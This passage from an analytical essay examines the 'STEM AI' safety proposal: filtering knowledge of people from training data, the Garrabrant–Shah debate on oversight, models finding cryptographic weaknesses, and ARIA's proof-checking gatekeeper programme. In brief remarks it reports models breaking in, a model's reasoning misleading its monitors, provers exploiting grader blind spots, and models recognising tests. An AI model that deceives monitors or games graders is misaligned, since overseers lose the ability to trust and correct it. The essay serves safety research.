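Other results suggest that the ignorance may not last as long. In *DETER* (2026), a filtered model with about 1 billion parameters caught up with an unfiltered one at predicting medical text after fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel. This may differ from O'Brien and colleagues' result partly because *DETER* measured text prediction, and a model can learn to predict the style of medical writing before it can answer questions about medicine.

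*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) raises a more theoretical objection. Filtering out every harmful document leaves the trained parameters with no information about those particular documents, but it doesn't determine how quickly the model could learn the subject later, and the permitted text may already have taught it much of what it needs. The paper also describes a change to the parameters that makes a model slower to retrain without changing its outputs. An unfiltered model with this change could be slower to retrain than a filtered one, so slow relearning doesn't prove that knowledge is absent.

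### Why people are harder to filter out than viruses

Filtering is easiest when the unwanted material is already labelled. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. Genetic databases record which organism a sequence came from, but text has no such labels for sentences that reveal something about their author or reader.

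Biological threats also have a distinctive vocabulary, and most documents don't mention them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why their filter worked when other researchers' attempts to filter out toxic language had mixed results. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies that a model can show without precise knowledge. Knowledge of people seems to include both precise facts about particular people and a general sense of what readers find convincing, which could come from almost any text that tries to convince them.

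Models can also learn from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more thorough filtering. It also describes evidence that models can infer general knowledge from separate hints in their training data.

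*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) comes closest to testing the removal of self-knowledge. Its filter removed discussion of AI and unfavourable portrayals of other non-human intelligent beings, flagging 9.3 percent of the pretraining data. Developers can spare that much data, but a filter for everything about people would probably flag most ordinary text. Current commercial filtering is much more limited. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal details.

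### What a mathematics corpus without people would leave out

Starting from mathematical text would make it much easier to remove knowledge of people from the training data, but deleting names would not be enough. A developer would have to decide what to do with many kinds of material.

| Material | What a model could learn about people | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, acknowledgements and disputes over credit | Who people are and what they want | Delete it |
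| Remarks such as "it is easy to see" | Which gaps readers will accept | Replace the remark with the missing step |
| Hints, common mistakes and marking schemes | How students think and what examiners reward | Keep only the problem and a full solution |
| Forum discussions and referee reports | How mathematicians object and persuade | Keep only the finished argument |
| Economics, game theory and studies of behaviour | How people make choices | Delete it, or keep only the abstract theorems |
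| Software for users and for training AI | What users do, and how developers test models | Delete it |

Some of these changes would do little harm to the system's mathematics, and filling the gaps in proofs might even help. Removing discussions would do more harm, because they often explain why an approach fails, which a finished proof rarely does. A developer could try to rewrite these explanations to remove traces of the people who wrote them, but at this scale a general model would have to do the work.

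A filter with a small error rate would also leave a lot of text about people in the data. If 5 percent of the 133-billion-token mathematics dataset concerns people and a filter catches 99 percent of that, about 66 million tokens would remain, more than 600 times as many as the model in *DETER* needed to catch up on medical text. The comparison is crude, since those tokens would be scattered remarks rather than whole articles on one subject, but it suggests that even this filter might be too weak.

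Formal proofs would be much easier to clean. A program can delete every comment from a Lean file without affecting the proof. It can also remove naming habits. Kripner and Straka already randomly rename the assumptions in NanoProof's training proofs and shuffle their order, though for a different reason.

The shortage of formal proofs that limited such systems in 2024 has also eased. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 has 17.4 million lines, by Superinteressante's count. At 40 characters per line, that is about 700 megabytes, more than the entire collection that Poesia and colleagues described. A developer could now train a much larger network from scratch on formal mathematics than was possible two years earlier. But general language models wrote most of this new material, and much of it may be repetitive, so its size probably overstates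 how much a new model could learn from it.

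## Is the proposal still of practical use?

Someone deciding in late 2026 whether to put money or effort into STEM AI could defend four different answers. General models may have made the proposal obsolete. The proposal may instead be untested, in which case the success of general models is no argument against it. Developers could also abandon the full proposal but keep parts of it. Or it may have been a bad idea from the start, because people can't supervise a system's reasoning without teaching the system about people.

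### Obsolete or untested

The argument that the proposal is obsolete rests on two premises: that the systems solving hard technical problems are general, and that a safety plan is useless if it doesn't apply to the systems people build. The results of 2026 leave little doubt about the first, and one funder had already acted on a similar premise. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, had earmarked £18 million for a dedicated team to develop machine learning for its Safeguarded AI programme, but it abandoned the plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that the last four or five leading models had all beaten his expectations, and that he now thought many of the abilities he wanted to fund would soon arrive anyway. The team would have adapted existing general models, so the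 decision isn't evidence about training on mathematics alone. But a team training a model from scratch would face the same competition and start later.

The second premise is weaker, because what people build can change. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If governments or laboratories decided that general models were too dangerous to use, a plan for building something narrower would become relevant again.

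No laboratory appears to have trained a large model the way the proposal describes, and nobody can infer from general models how capable or safe such a model would have been. Even if a restricted system could compete with general models, it might not be much harder to corrupt.

A small experiment could address the safety question. Researchers could train two provers of the same size to the same level of skill, one on mathematical text with the information about people filtered out and the other on ordinary text. They could then reward both using a grader of prose proofs with known blind spots, and measure how quickly each learned to exploit them. The difference might be small, because reinforcement learning can find a grader's weakness by trial and error even if the prover has no information about who marks proofs or why. Kripner and Straka trained their small prover in less than three days,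 so cost is not a major obstacle, but models of that size may be too weak to show the effect.

### What Garrabrant and Shah disagreed about

In 2021, Scott Garrabrant, who had co-written *Thoughts on Human Models*, and Rohin Shah of DeepMind discussed the case against ever wanting such a system. Garrabrant thought it plausible that AI could do powerful scientific work without modelling people, that such AI would be easier to align, and that its work might be enough to get the world through the most dangerous period. He thought the chance of all three being true was high enough to deserve much more attention than it was getting, though he didn't think it likely.

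His main reason had changed since the 2019 essay. He now argued that if a system should have no thoughts about people at all, overseers only have to check whether it is thinking about people. Even with imperfect tools for inspecting a network, they might be able to distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people after twenty years of work. It seemed hopeless to him to distinguish a system that models people to help them from one that models people to manipulate them, because the two would be doing nearly the same thing.

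Shah agreed that modelling people is close to manipulating them but was more optimistic about oversight. He also thought that a system's task mostly determines how much it learns about people, so a physics system would learn little about them even if it were trained on human feedback.

Garrabrant persuaded Shah to qualify this. Feedback on results, such as whether a prediction came true, need not contain much information about people, but feedback on process, where people judge how the system reasoned, does, because nobody has a standard of good reasoning independent of human judgement. Shah guessed, with a number he admitted to making up, that process feedback might increase a physics system's information about people tenfold. For a marketing system it would add perhaps 1 percent, since marketing is already about people.

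The best argument that STEM AI was never desirable is that safety may require people to correct a system's reasoning, and their corrections would teach it about people. If so, nobody has corrected the reasoning of a system that knows nothing about people. Garrabrant acknowledged this risk. Such a system would have to use a long search, somewhat like evolution, to discover how to reason, and might end up with methods that people find alien. He considered this a different kind of risk from manipulation and wanted researchers to explore both.

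Later training methods support the claim that oversight teaches a model about the people overseeing it. DeepSeek's prose prover starts with the parameters of a grader trained on experts' marks, so it starts with what the grader learned about how reviewers judge an argument. Formal mathematics is a partial exception to Shah's point about process, because Lean checks every step of a proof by a standard that doesn't depend on people. However, Lean can't check how the prover chose those steps.

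The argument also fails to distinguish between inspecting a system to adjust it and inspecting it only to decide whether to use or discard it. The system learns from people only in the first case, although in the second, some information from the inspection still influences the design of each replacement. A developer could therefore oversee a STEM AI without training it on human judgement. This would be expensive, because the developer would have to start again after finding a fault instead of correcting the model.

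Shah also raised an objection about scale. He mostly accepted that a STEM AI somewhat smarter than people would be safer, because it couldn't deceive people without understanding them. He worried more about a vastly smarter one. If it had goals, it would need resources, which would give it a reason to study the world and the people in it, and it might learn quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on such a system forever.

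Shah thought that the approach based on human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work, taking into account the whole plan and not just its risks. He also predicted that learning to reason from people would usually be easier than rediscovering reasoning from scratch, and that developers would have adopted human feedback for its convenience even if nobody had worried about safety. The first prediction has held up well, and the success of general models fits the second. Neither settles whether Garrabrant was right about inspection. Models that recognise tests and speculate about graders have made his worry more concrete, but general models also reason in readable English, which gives overseers much more to check than a network trained only on formal proofs would.

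More recent statements divide along similar lines. In 2025 Dalrymple said that feedback from a proof-checking kernel is much harder for an AI system to exploit than ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This is close to the concern for an independent audit in *Thoughts on Human Models*, except that Dalrymple expects general models to write the proofs. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director of Safeguarded AI, puts more weight on human involvement. Her May 2026 plan calls for tools that help people follow and direct research that AI agents do far faster than people could. It also calls for methods of finding out what risks the people affected would accept, and a system that helps with this has to learn about people.

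### Could it help to align other systems?

Hubinger worried about how STEM AI would be used. He thought it was the only one of his eleven plans that could not be used for alignment research, because its safety depends on the AI never reasoning about people, including how to align AI with them. But it would still speed up technology, possibly including the technology for building AI. This could make powerful AI easier to build without making it easier to align.

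He saw two ways this might be avoided. The system's inventions could give its owners a large enough lead to invest heavily in aligning other AI, or the owners could use the system to work on something that might help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation (simulating a person's brain on a computer). He was unsure how much the second would help. In the conversation, Garrabrant gave a similar example of using the AI to develop enormous computers and scanning technology, then letting simulated people work on the hard questions. Garrabrant called the plan silly and offered it only to show that technical ability could in principle be converted into safety.

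Hubinger's claim seems too broad, since some alignment research is mathematics or engineering. A STEM AI could prove properties of a learning algorithm or verify the software that confines another model. A participant in the conversation suggested that it could also study decision theory, the mathematics of choice, which concerns agents in general rather than people in particular. Garrabrant replied that thinking about agents was already frightening, though less so than thinking about people. But a STEM AI could not recognise that an answer is manipulative, or that an instruction leaves out something people would obviously want.

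General models already do work of this kind. When Anthropic searched for further break-ins by its models in 2026, Claude reviewed millions of transcripts, which a prover limited to mathematics could not have interpreted. In a less encouraging example, Mythos 5's reasoning misled the monitors. A monitor must be able to follow an argument to be useful, but this also makes it possible for a bad argument to persuade it.

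A laboratory that replaced its general models with STEM AIs would lose most of this help. It could keep a general model only for oversight, but it would still have to make that model trustworthy.

### Mathematical results with strategic consequences

Hubinger's concern about dangerous technology became much less hypothetical in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new cryptographic attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was an improved attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to learn how much security margin the full cipher has. Neither attack affected any system in use.

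More serious findings followed. In a joint statement in December, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new American standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies reported them to the US government, withheld their methods, and moved up the replacement of their own cryptography to the first half of 2027.

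VandeHei adds that the laboratories have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the results.

The companies have not identified the affected systems, but RSA, a widely used method, shows how a mathematical result can matter this much. The owner of an RSA key multiplies two secret prime numbers and publishes the product. With the toy primes 61 and 53, the product is 3233. The owner also publishes an exponent, say 17, and keeps a private exponent d, chosen so that

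17 × d leaves remainder 1 when divided by (61 − 1) × (53 − 1) = 3120

Here d = 2753, since 17 × 2753 = 46,801 = 15 × 3120 + 1. Anyone who can split 3233 into its primes can calculate d and read messages meant for the owner. The products used in practice often have more than 600 digits, and they are secure because nobody knows a fast enough way to factor them.

A system that had never encountered the idea of a secret could still find a fast factoring method, because factoring is a problem in pure mathematics. Its ignorance would prevent it from planning to read anyone's messages, but any person who obtained the method could use it to read messages whose encryption relies on factoring being hard.

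Formal checking doesn't help with this risk either, because a correct attack passes the check. An attacker may not need a proof at all. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is easy to verify by running the code to see whether it recovers keys. Subtler improvements like the one on AES are harder to verify, and a Lean proof can help with those.

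The models that found these weaknesses could also help repair the damage, for example by rewriting software to use the new standards. A STEM AI trained on engineering could probably do much of that too. The two approaches differ very little on this risk, and the way to reduce it is to control who can use the system and who sees its results.

### Keeping some of the parts

The parts of the proposal that developers could most easily keep are narrow provers, formal scores and restricted outputs. They are worth different amounts.

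A narrow prover can be a useful tool for a general model, as AlphaProof was for Gemini on some of the harder Erdős problems. The safety benefit is small when the general model chooses the strategy and writes the requests, because that model keeps all its capabilities. The benefit is larger when the narrow prover can do the whole job. For example, a company that only needs proofs of fixed geometric statements could run a system like AlphaGeometry without a general model.

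Formal scores are the most valuable part of the proposal. They remove the reward for persuading a grader, they take few resources once the problems are in Lean, and most makers of provers already use them. But they work only for tasks that people can state exactly.

Restricting a system's outputs protects the people who receive its work. If a general model submits proofs to a checker and its users see only whether each one passed, the model can send them at most one bit per theorem, leaving aside signals such as timing. A thousand theorems would give it 125 bytes, roughly enough for one long sentence. If the users read the proofs themselves, this limit no longer applies, since the files for the Riemann hypothesis alone came to around 700 megabytes. Showing only pass or fail would also keep the details of an attack on a cipher from leaking out. But few customers would accept this restriction,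 because mathematicians usually want to understand the proof and engineers need the design itself.

None of these parts requires the model to be ignorant of people, so they are easy to adopt, but they don't provide the protection Hubinger expected from that ignorance. Shah supported a looser version of the idea, which was to steer AI toward work like physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. A developer can do that with a general model, though the model keeps whatever it already knows.

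### ARIA's programme as a partial heir

The Safeguarded AI plan combines formal scores with restricted outputs. It grew out of Mathematics for Safe AI, a research area that Dalrymple (2023) outlined for ARIA. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which he co-wrote, describes the general approach. A world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

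Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed to build a "gatekeeper" on this basis. Suppose that an AI system is to balance an electricity grid. Ordinary tests try a finite number of situations. The gatekeeper would instead require a proof that

P(unsafe outcome | C) ≤ p for every C in I

where I is an infinite family of plausible starting conditions, such as combinations of demand and weather, and p is the risk that people have agreed to accept. General models would help to write the world model, search for the proof, and provide the network from which developers train the controller. Teams of people would audit the world model, because a proof about the wrong grid is worthless.

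The programme keeps STEM AI's independent check and its idea of confining a system to a domain. Because it relies mostly on general models, it drops STEM-only training and no longer tries to keep systems ignorant of people. It replaces the condition on what a system thinks about with one on what the system does. A controller could pass whatever it thinks about, provided the proof covers its behaviour.

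Some proofs of this kind are much easier to check than to find. A Lyapunov function, for example, measures how far a system is from rest and always falls over time. If a disturbance x halves at every step, V(x) = x² is such a function, because the next value is x²/4. Finding a suitable V for a real grid may take a lot of searching, which AI can do. A small trusted program then checks the result, so it doesn't matter what the AI knows about the engineers.

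ARIA has narrowed its plans since 2024. It moved the £18 million for machine learning into tools for writing and checking proofs. It also cancelled the next stage of its work on physical systems such as power grids and turned to cybersecurity. In mid-2026, the agency explained on its *Safeguarded AI* page that AI had advanced faster than it projected, and that the programme could no longer assume developers might keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available. Ammann adds that an international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall for power and water systems as a first demonstration.

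In August 2026 ARIA reorganised its research into seven areas and moved Mathematics for Safe AI into a new one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. ARIA's *Opportunity spaces* states that every live programme continues as planned and that the old area's remit continues in full. In December, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed £59 million in backing and an open call for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team will then try to break the software. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

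The programme's dependence on general models leaves one of the original problems in place. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, people will mainly need to trust the specifications and assumptions, and the programme wants AI to help write those too. A model that understands its users could lead them toward an incomplete specification, and every proof would still pass. One of the open questions Ammann lists for the programme is whether the leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.
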